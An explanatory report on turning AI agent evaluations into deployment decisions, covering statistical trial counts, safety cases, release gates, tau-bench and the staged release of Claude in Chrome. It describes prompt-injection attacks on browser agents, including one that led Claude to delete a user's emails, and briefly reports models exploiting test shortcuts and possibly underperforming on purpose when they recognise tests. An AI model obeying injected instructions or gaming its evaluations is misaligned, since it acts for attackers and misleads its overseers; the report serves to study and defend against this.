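# How evaluation results feed into decisions to deploy AI agents

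## From a test result to a decision to deploy

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take actions over many steps instead of only answering. For example, the model behind a chatbot that explains how to dispute a bill becomes an agent when someone connects it to a mailbox and a payment system and asks it to settle the dispute. Deployment means putting an agent to real use, whether the users are the public, a company's customers or staff at the company that built it.

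Companies, regulators and outside reviewers evaluate agents to decide whether to deploy them, to whom, and with how much freedom to act. An evaluation is a test or study that should show what an agent can do, what it tends to do, or what it does in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that such tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. It acknowledges that "safer" means the new model scored better than the old one on a set of tests that somebody built. The law seldom sets a passing score. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) found that regulators in the European Union and the United States call for evaluation but don't specify how to do it or how good a result has to be. Developers and deployers mostly decide both themselves.

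### What changes when a model can act

An evaluator can test a question-answering model by giving it a fixed list of questions and reporting the share it answers correctly. Suppose instead that an agent pays suppliers' invoices for a company. It reads each emailed invoice, looks up the order, checks the amount and sends the money. An error at an early step carries through to the later ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors will complete a 20-step job only about 82% of the time. An evaluator who reads only the agent's final message will also miss a payment to the wrong account, so someone has to check the ledger.

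Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that the features that make agents useful also make them hard to evaluate. Agents call tools, change the state of the systems they work in, and adapt to what they find, so the result depends on more than the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and retry logic around the model. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. The token budget also affects results. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as performance under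 that harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

The deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to use, also sets its permissions. A test of an invoice agent that drafts payments for a clerk is weak evidence about one that sends them, even if both contain the same model. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 sources on evaluating and governing agents, reports that a model's refusals in text do not reliably carry over to its actions through tools. El Filali and Bedar hold that a single correct output "proves nothing" because an agent may behave differently each time it runs, and that an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even when its average score is high.

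### From measurement to decision

Several steps lie between a test result and a decision, and any of them can go wrong even if the others are sound. Somebody tests the agent and records the result, for instance that the invoice agent paid 750 test invoices without a mistake. Somebody then draws a claim from that result, such as that the agent will make a wrong payment less than once in 250 invoices. A decision rule links the claim to an action by stating which results permit, limit or forbid deployment. A person or a committee then decides. Once the agent is at work, the company observes what it does to confirm the claim or find evidence against it.

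The decision itself is rarely a plain yes or no. The options differ in what they do to the risk.

| Decision | For the invoice agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Clerks go on paying by hand | No failures by the agent, and no savings |
| Limit the users | One department tries the agent for three months | Fewer occasions for failure |
| Limit the permissions | The agent pays only known suppliers, up to a set amount | Each failure costs less |
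| Require human approval | A clerk confirms every payment | Fewer failures get through, but the savings shrink |
| Release | The agent pays all invoices | Full savings and full exposure |
| Withdraw | The company cuts the agent off from the payment system | No new failures; money already sent may be gone |

Several recent proposals try to make the steps from test result to deployment decision explicit. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) offers a specification that software can check. Evidence is an observation, such as the record of a tool call. A claim states that the agent passed or failed on one defined behaviour, and cites evidence. Fixed rules then determine whether the evidence proves the claim, and whether the agent gets PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. For example, a test email containing prompt injection (hidden text that an agent can mistake for instructions) is evidence of an attack, but proving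 that the agent obeyed requires a record of something the agent did. A behaviour that the evaluation left undecided never counts as a pass. The specification also keeps scores separate from decisions, and one of the reference cases illustrates why. An agent scored 96.1 for resistance to hallucination (making things up) although it had failed on 2 of the 16 claims that applied, and another 8 were left out because the evaluator had malfunctioned.

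The most debatable of these rules concerns AI judges, the models many evaluators use to mark another model's work. Under *EIO-Agents*, even a unanimous verdict from such judges can send a release to human review but cannot block it. This protects a sound agent from a judge's mistake. But when only a judge can spot a harm, such as an invented clinical fact, the outcome depends on the human reviewer, unless the deployer has declared that use off limits beforehand. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company that created the specification, acknowledges that the software can confirm that a record follows from its evidence, but not that the test run took place.

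A decision rule can be much simpler. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes one for a conversational agent already in production, with three layers of tests. A layer is marked "promote" if every check passes, "hold" if some fail but at least 60 percent pass, and "rollback" if fewer pass. The release goes ahead only if all three layers are marked "promote", and a single "rollback" blocks it. For now, only the first layer is an automatic gate that a change must pass before release; staff weigh the results of the other two by hand. An outsider could easily verify whether the team had followed this rule. But the 60 percent threshold applies regardless of how much harm a failure would do.

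*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts with the error rate that an organisation will tolerate. Each candidate rule sets a threshold and a number of rounds in which an answer may pass it. Answers that pass are released, and the rest go to a person. Experts mark the pilot answers that each rule would release, because the tolerated error rate applies only to released answers. The method looks for rules that keep this rate below a limit, α, and picks the one that automates the most work. δ caps the probability of picking a rule that breaks the limit. With α at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the organisation accepts a 5 percent risk of having chosen a rule under which more than 1 released answer in 100 is wrong.

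### What makes a measurement trustworthy

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim drawn from it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions that biochemists ask about one another's papers, namely what the experiment measured and which claims that supports. Her example from AI testing is a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Even if the test is good, success on it is not direct evidence that the model can help somebody rescue a failed experiment, though the two skills may overlap.

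At a Brookings Institution workshop in October 2025, more than 40 specialists discussed how to evaluate AI agents. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion and borrows three kinds of validity from older sciences of measurement. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of whether invoices were "paid correctly", for example, should check that the right supplier got the money, not only that the amount matched. Content validity is whether the test covers the range of real cases, so the test invoices should include foreign currencies, duplicates and forgeries if the real ones do. Predictive validity is whether the test result predicts what happens in use. To establish this, Tabassi and colleagues see no substitute for trials in realistic settings: controlled pilots, deliberate attacks by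 testers, and monitored use by real people.

Some distortions are specific to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successes the model had exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's playbook describes this case and lists other hazards: the model may have seen the answers in training, the task may be impossible as set, or the model may refuse to take part or recognise the test and deliberately underperform. A reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell whether any of these occurred.

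Trust also requires a tester who is free to report bad news. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk assessment in 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews cannot know how many others a company vetoed.

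Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators in later work of this kind need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR, whose team now has access similar to an employee's, will publish its results. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, another evaluator of advanced models, warns that even with good access, evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

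### How many clean trials are enough

For the invoice agent, the company can base its deployment decision on a count of failures. Suppose each correct payment saves the company $2 of a clerk's time and each wrong one costs it $500. If the agent fails at a rate p, the average gain per invoice is 2(1 − p) − 500p dollars, which is above zero only when p is below 2/502, or roughly 0.4 percent. A natural rule is to deploy if the evidence shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true failure rate is below this break-even rate.

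Suppose the company runs n independent trials and sees no failures. An agent with failure rate p produces a clean record with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5 percent, since a clean record would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. The company therefore needs about 750 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.004. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for clean test records, which gives 748 trials for a single step and a single attempt.

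The test is demanding. A break-even agent passes about one time in twenty, as intended, but an agent that fails only once in 1,000 invoices, and so earns the company about $1.50 on each, gets through 750 trials without a failure only 47 percent of the time. A company that sees one failure will therefore be tempted to keep testing, which is legitimate if it planned for this. With exactly one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so the company would need nearly 1,200 trials. It cannot legitimately start again after each failure until it gets 750 clean trials in a row, because a break-even agent would eventually do so, after about 4,800 trials on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note more generally that an acceptance rule needs its own calculation if it allows failures or is chosen after seeing results.

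All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the 750 test invoices are all ordinary ones, on which the agent fails once in 10,000 times. Suppose also that one in twenty real invoices is of a kind the test left out, and that the agent fails on one in ten of those. The agent has a 93 percent chance of passing the test, but in use it fails on about 0.5 percent of invoices and loses the company an average of more than 50 cents per invoice. A dishonest supplier makes things worse, because he will look for the kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong and may succeed far more often than the average failure rate on honest invoices would suggest.

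The trials must be independent as well. If the company ran 75 invoices ten times each, and the agent's failures depend on the invoice more than on the luck of the run, it has something closer to 75 trials than to 750. The bound is then about 4 percent, ten times too high. (Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how steadily an agent does the same job.)

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the step from test to use the "transport assumption". They study tests of dangerous abilities, where the agent's success is the bad outcome, so the assumption is that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened beforehand. Neither the test results nor more trials of the same kind can show whether this assumption holds.

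Their work also shows how much the claim depends on conditions outside the test record. Suppose a dangerous task has four stages, testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it fails all forty times. The testers want 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has already passed.

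Testing can also miss failures that are rare but very expensive. Suppose that once in 100,000 invoices the agent lets a fraudster into the company's bank account, at a cost of $1 million. This adds $10 to the average cost of an invoice, five times what a correct payment is worth. The chance that 750 trials would reveal the failure is below 1 percent. Considering these failures alone, the company breaks even at two per million invoices, and it would need about 1.5 million trials without one to show that the actual rate is lower. This calculation covers only the average cost, which is of little use to a company that could not survive a single $1 million loss.

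Changing the deployment is usually cheaper than running a million trials. If the company restricts the agent so that no failure can cost more than $50, the break-even rate rises to almost 4 percent, and about 78 trials without a failure are enough. A cap on payments alone may not achieve this, since the fraudster in the example got past the agent and into the account. But the calculation shows why limiting an agent's permissions can justify releasing it on modest evidence, and why the same evidence would not justify lifting the limit later.

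### When counting runs out

When failures are too rare or too harmful to count, developers can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For the invoice agent, the smaller claims might be that it has no access to the bank login, that the bank rejects payments to unknown accounts, and that a clerk sees any change to a supplier's details. Engineers can test each claim directly, without waiting for a fraud.

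Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this form on a much larger scale. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users do not want) rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has thought of the relevant threats. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure lets a critic point to the claim that seems weakest. But several claims use words like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and there is no equivalent of 3/n for combining them.

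The argument also rests on assumptions about the tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name several, including that the testers considered all the important threats, that the test tasks represent the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They want regulation to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They also think that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied their proposal strictly would stop much work. A milder version would limit an agent's permissions in proportion to what remains unproven. Under Apollo Research's proposal, which needs no new law, outside evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

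### Who answers for the decision

A trustworthy measurement does not determine who is responsible for acting on it. Tabassi and colleagues observe that AI systems have no legal personality, so accountability rests with people and organisations, though how to divide it among developer, deployer and user is unsettled. Within a company, responsibility requires at least a named person or body that makes the decision and can refuse to deploy. El Filali and Bedar argue that engineers should not own evaluation alone, because its thresholds determine how much risk the whole organisation accepts.

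The person deciding whether to deploy needs a rule fixed before the results come in. A team that has spent months on the invoice agent and then sees two failures in 750 trials will find reasons to discount them. Some of those reasons may be good, but without a prior rule nobody can tell which. The decider also needs a record of the tests, the thresholds and the grounds for the decision. El Filali and Bedar argue that without such a record, accountability is reduced to informal judgement and justification after the fact.

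*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) turns much of this into a checklist for organisations, which includes measurable acceptance criteria, tests of complete workflows in an environment close to production, a log of the agent's steps, and a rollback procedure. An organisation should also define which of the agent's decisions need human review before they take effect, which need it afterwards, and which need none.

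Koch and Wellbrock suggest sorting these rules by asking whether the system can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether an intervention would come in time, and whether logs could later show what took place. "No payment above $1,000 without approval" meets the first three conditions, so software can enforce it immediately. A duplicate invoice under a new number may go unnoticed at the time and turn up in an audit. Whether the agent treats small suppliers fairly requires human judgement, and an automatic check would probably block good payments without making the treatment fairer.

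A company can roll back a deployment within minutes by cutting the agent's access, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has sent a payment, for example, the bank may not return the money. The harder an action is to undo, the more evidence decision-makers should have before permitting it.

### Approval that has to be renewed

An agent can change after it passes its tests, as its developer updates the model, somebody connects a new tool or its memory fills up. The invoices it handles can change too. In May 2026, researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their published consensus, with contributors from 13 countries, rejects one-time approval. Deployers should set the conditions under which they will widen or narrow an agent's autonomy, and reassess it for as long as it operates. Monitoring should run independently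 of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports.

Using the agent also produces better evidence than the test did, because its errors occur under the conditions that matter. If the company pays 10,000 invoices a month, a break-even agent will make about 40 wrong payments in the first month. The company has to find these errors to learn from them. Suppliers complain more quickly about a missing payment than about a double one, so the company would need to audit a random sample of payments rather than wait for complaints.

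An organization can then write the rule for withdrawing an agent in advance, as it did the rule for release. For example, it could suspend the agent's permission to pay invoices if an audit of 1,000 finds five or more wrong payments. If the agent gets 1 in 1,000 payments wrong on average, fewer than 0.5 percent of audits would lead to suspension. If its failure rate rose to 1 in 100, 97 percent of audits would.

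## Claude in Chrome and the widening of its release

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension through which Anthropic's Claude models read web pages, click links, type and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, widened access in November 2025 and made it generally available in August 2026. The company decided each step itself. It repeatedly tested how well the agent withstood prompt injection and cited the results both times it widened access.

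### How testers measure prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same input, so it has to work out which words are the user's instructions and which are only material to read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and an agent that follows the injected instructions acts for the attacker with the user's logins. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a test in which a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. In November 2025, Anthropic explained that browsers are especially risky because any page, advertisement or script may carry an attack and because a browser agent can take many different actions.

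The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, such as answering emails, plant an attack where the agent is likely to encounter it, and check what the agent did. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests), Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, because an agent that never opens the email containing an attack has not resisted it. Another Claude model judged whether each attack had worked. According to Anthropic, this judge missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted a failed one as a success. From February 2026, a program checked the outcome instead.

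An attack's success rate per attempt can differ greatly from its rate per scenario. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off, based on ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, and at least once in 62.8 percent of scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about 98 percent of scenarios. The weaknesses were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and someone who often gives the agent those tasks faces a higher risk than the average rate.

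### The first test and the first 1,000 users

Before the preview, Anthropic ran 123 test cases representing 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. The safeguards at launch included instructions to Claude on handling sensitive data and a ban on financial, adult and pirated-content sites. Anthropic had also begun to test classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to humans, the success rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero.

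With only 123 test cases, the 11.2 percent success rate is quite uncertain. (11.2 percent of 123 is 13.8, so Anthropic presumably averaged over repeated runs or left out some cases.) If about 14 of 123 independent attacks succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 7 to 18 percent. But each scenario had about four cases, which may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 29 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 4 to 27 percent. The improvement is easier to trust than either rate alone, provided that Anthropic tried the same attacks before and after.

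The zero on the browser-specific set may be weak evidence. Anthropic didn't state the number of attempts, but the smallest number that yields 35.7 percent is 14, with 5 successes. With only 14 attempts, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, a true rate of 19 percent would still produce zero successes one time in twenty.

Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude seldom stops for approval. By default, users of the preview controlled which sites Claude could enter, and Claude asked before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. The 11.2 percent figure therefore probably overstates the risk that a careful user faced from the kinds of attack tested.

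On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. He found it hard to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk, as site permissions and confirmations require them to do. Still, he thought Anthropic's approach was the most clear-sighted he had seen.

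Human assistants aren't completely reliable either, since people fall for phishing. But the comparison is limited because a phisher has to deceive people one at a time, while a single planted text can work on every agent that reads it.

Anthropic had said in the announcement that it was going ahead because internal tests cannot fully reproduce what people ask for in real browsing, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears there. It wanted trusted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it advised them to keep the agent off financial, legal and medical sites.

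This is a good argument for a pilot, but 1,000 users may not produce much evidence about rare attacks. If one user in 100 encountered a prompt injection each month, about seven would have encountered one in the three weeks before Anthropic expanded the preview. Even at a success rate of 11.2 percent, there would have been a 46 percent chance that none of those attacks worked, so Anthropic could not have used an absence of reported harm to tell a rate of 11 percent from one of 1 percent. The pilot could still turn up unfamiliar attacks and false alarms, and Anthropic says it now trains its models partly on attacks found by monitoring real use.

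### From 1,000 users to general availability

Releasing an agent to users in stages limits how many people a failure can affect before the developer finds it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) give the dates of the first five stages of Claude in Chrome's release. Max is a premium subscription.

| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate announced | Reason or change announced |
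|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | To learn from trusted users |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None | New features, including longer tasks |
| 29 September 2025 | The rest of the Max waiting list | None | New default model, more features |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 | Better resistance to prompt injection |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers | None | Months of real-world testing |
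| August 2026 | All paying subscribers, as a finished product | 0 to 0.3% with the newest models | Confidence in the improved defences |

Anthropic published no numerical threshold for any of these steps. In August 2025 it said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely, and that it would expand access gradually as its safeguards and confidence grew. Three weeks later it let in ten times as many users and announced no new rate. Whether this broke the commitment depends on whether 10,000 users counts as a wider release, which Anthropic had not defined.

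In November, Anthropic wrote that better robustness had "informed our decision" to open the extension to all Max subscribers, and in the same post that a 1 percent attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk". An outsider cannot tell what result would have made the company wait. If it had promised in August to expand only when attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time against every model on offer, Opus 4.5 would have passed in November at 1.4 percent and Sonnet 4.5 at 1.9 percent. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, which had become the extension's default model in mid-October, would have failed at 2.4 percent.

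Anthropic also gave the agent more freedom as the measured rates fell. On the day of the November expansion, it added an option for users to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further permission. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a larger change in August 2026, when Claude began to approve actions it judged safe, unless the user switched this off. A classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase.

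The ban on financial sites has meanwhile become a request for permission, as Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* shows. Since every paying subscriber already had access, the August 2026 step mainly widened what the agent could do alone. (Utah's staged release of a prescription-renewal agent is explicitly based on the degree of human review.)

### Why the rates are not one series

Anthropic changed the attacks, the scenarios and the scoring over the course of its evaluations, so the results of 11.2, 1.4 and 0.08 percent can't be read as a single downward trend.

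For the November 2025 test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each web environment. Each published rate is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so there were probably only a few dozen environments. The launch safeguards had halved the attacks' success rate in the August test, but here they reduced it only from 13.8 to 10.7 percent for Sonnet 4. The new safeguards reduced it to 2.0 percent. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, because the model and the attacker stayed the same.

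In February 2026 Anthropic reported results from an expanded test with 389 scenarios and ten attempts in each. Attacks on Opus 4.6 with a newer set of safeguards succeeded 0.08 percent of the time, or about 3 times in 3,890 attempts. An older set had let only one attack through, but the newer set raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. A difference of two attacks could easily be chance, so accepting it in exchange for far fewer false alarms seems reasonable.

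The clearest sign that the tests aren't comparable comes from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic ran on three of them with safeguards from November 2025.

| Results published | Attacks | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Automated, 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | 0.21% |
| August 2026 | Devised by professional red-teamers | 16.7% |

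Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, or reasoning at length before acting, only in the last test. But extended thinking had made little difference to Opus 4.5 in the February test, where attacks succeeded 6.4 percent of the time with it and 5.1 percent without it, before safeguards were applied. So most of the eightyfold gap between the second and third rows probably comes from the attacks.

By August 2026, no attack in the original evaluation succeeded against the newest models, even with the extra safeguards off. The evaluation was saturated, meaning that models did so well on it that it could no longer be used to compare them. Anthropic therefore replaced it with new attacks that professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had developed in 129 more complex environments.

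When Anthropic first published results from this harder test in May 2026, the extension had been open to all paying subscribers for five months. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 was compromised in at most 0.5 percent of attempts. The older Sonnet 4.6, also with safeguards, was compromised in 23.6 percent of attempts with extended thinking and in nearly half of the scenarios. A low score on the earlier tests had not ruled out weaknesses this large.

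Anthropic's safety guide tells users that the current configuration with Opus 4.8 reduces the attack success rate to less than 0.08 percent. The guide doesn't give the number of trials, and the figure fits two tests. In the February test of Opus 4.6, 3 of 3,890 attempts succeeded, or 0.077 percent. In the red-teamers' test, which Anthropic reported in July 2026, 1 of 1,290 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with its strongest safeguards, or 0.078 percent. If those 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.37 percent. The ten attempts on each scenario are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

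No attack in the July test succeeded against Opus 5 with the same safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that this result holds only in "auto mode", which combines probes that screen incoming content for hidden instructions with the classifier that checks outgoing actions. Without the probes or the classifier, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded.

Even in auto mode, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 percent of scenarios. The red-teamers had also developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who studied it directly. When Claude in Chrome became generally available, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.3 percent for another new model, Fable 5, and said it had checked by hand that all the successful attacks were in low-severity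 scenarios.

### From a rate per attack to harm per user

The expected number of successful attacks in a month is the number of users, times the average number of attacks each user's agent encounters that month, times the attack success rate. Anthropic's tests estimate only the success rate.

Suppose again that one user in 100 meets an attack each month. At a success rate of 11.2 percent, about one attack a month succeeds among 1,000 users, and about 11 succeed among 10,000. At a rate of 1.4 percent, 140 succeed among a million users. Each user then faces one-eighth of the risk in the pilot, but the number of successful attacks is more than 100 times greater. To keep that number at the pilot's level with a million users, Anthropic would have to cut the success rate a thousandfold, from 11.2 percent to about 0.01 percent.

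These totals count every successful attack equally, although a stolen password matters more than a deleted newsletter. They are also calculated as if attackers don't respond to the size of the target. A widely used agent is a more attractive target, because planting a text takes no more effort when a thousand agents read it than when one does.

Anthropic points out that its test attackers have advantages real ones usually lack. They can refine their attacks directly on the test scenarios, and repeated attempts don't get them caught, so attacks could succeed less often in real use. But Anthropic also says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, and criminals can keep looking after the test is over.

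The pilot was an opportunity to estimate how often users' agents meet attacks, but none of Anthropic's announcements of wider access gives the number of attacks that users encountered or the number that succeeded. Outsiders would learn more from even a rough count than from a more precise attack success rate.

In the meantime, Anthropic leaves part of the risk with users, who remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or handle legal documents, medical information or sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile with no access to such accounts.

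### Independent tests of browser agents

An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a hijacked agent can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, examined this in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* for seven products: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They ran their experiments in late January and early February 2026, before Anthropic introduced automatic approval in its Chrome extension.

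The same-origin policy is the browser rule that keeps websites apart. For example, it prevents a malicious page from reading a bank's page, even when the bank's page is embedded in it. An agent that can read both pages may carry information from one to the other, so the separation then depends on how well the agent resists injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft of data only on ChatGPT Atlas. They found the preconditions for one in Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet, but did not carry it out. They advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it has unusually strong powers, including the ability to insert code into web pages. Anthropic had not replied to their report when they published. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made the agents less useful but more secure.

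Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study makes Anthropic's success rates more important, because a successful injection can do a lot of harm in a product with such broad access. They didn't measure success rates themselves, so the study can't show that Anthropic's were wrong. They argue that developers should also redesign what an agent can reach, instead of relying only on the model and the user to stop attacks.

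On 5 August 2026, shortly before Claude in Chrome became generally available, the security company Zenity Labs presented an attack that had compromised it and four other browser agents, according to Heath Callahan of Forkast. A demonstration like this does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

Outsiders can examine Anthropic's inference in detail partly because the company publishes so much of its testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no agent-specific safety evaluation and no third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet, which also browses and acts on its own. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but no evaluation results for Comet that a critic could compare with Anthropic's 11.2 percent.

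## Business agents released after automated tests

Anthropic made a separate decision each time it widened the release of Claude in Chrome. A company that changes its customer-service or coding agent every week can't deliberate that way over every change, so some companies use a release gate, a check that every new version must pass before it is released.

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle booking changes and refunds. Its engineers write a set of tasks, each with a customer's request and the correct outcome. They choose a program, a person or another AI model to grade the results, and set a pass mark, such as 90 percent. Whenever someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, the new version attempts every task, and it goes live only if it reaches the pass mark. The airline then monitors real conversations and adds the failures it finds to the task set. The process is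 the same for a coding agent, except that the tasks are usually to fix faults in a program, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code.

Writing tasks and graders by hand is slow. *From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) describes how Columbia University and the company Arklex AI use simulated customers to test agents automatically before deployment. A company can also ask an AI coding assistant to write the evaluation, but *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found this unreliable. In tests on 20 agents, the code that assistants wrote without special guidance ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt only 17.5 percent of the time. Some assistants planned a sensible assessment but then wrote code that merely counted keywords, which could pass an agent that mentioned a refund without issuing it. Detailed guidance on how to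 evaluate agents raised the first-attempt success rate to 65 percent.

### Measuring consistency with tau-bench

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched a public test for such agents, called tau-bench, in June 2024. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the latest version, calls tau-bench the de facto standard.

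The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. A second AI model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes a task only if every check succeeds.

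The grading program checks only the end state, so an agent that confirms a cancellation it never made will fail. But an agent that cancels a booking before the customer has agreed will pass if cancellation was the right outcome. The systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia entry *Τ-bench* notes that the test's creators acknowledged this. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as forgetting a preference, and the agent may then fail through no fault of its own.

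The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Tau-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k)/C(n, k). For a task with six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent.

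The figure of 43 percent assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth would also average 90 percent, but its pass^8 would be 90 percent. For a given average, equal difficulty produces the lowest possible pass^k. Real agents fall between these two cases. In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25 percent on all eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2 percent.

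If an airline's agent handles 1,000 requests a day with a 90 percent success rate, it will fail about 100 of them, whatever its pass^8. But pass^k can help the airline choose a remedy. If the agent always fails at the same kinds of request, the airline can send those to a person. If it fails unpredictably, the airline has to check every consequential action or accept the losses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends tau-bench for studying consistency, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations.

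### What audits found wrong with the tests

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of ways a test of agents can mislead, and applies it to ten popular tests. It reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent.

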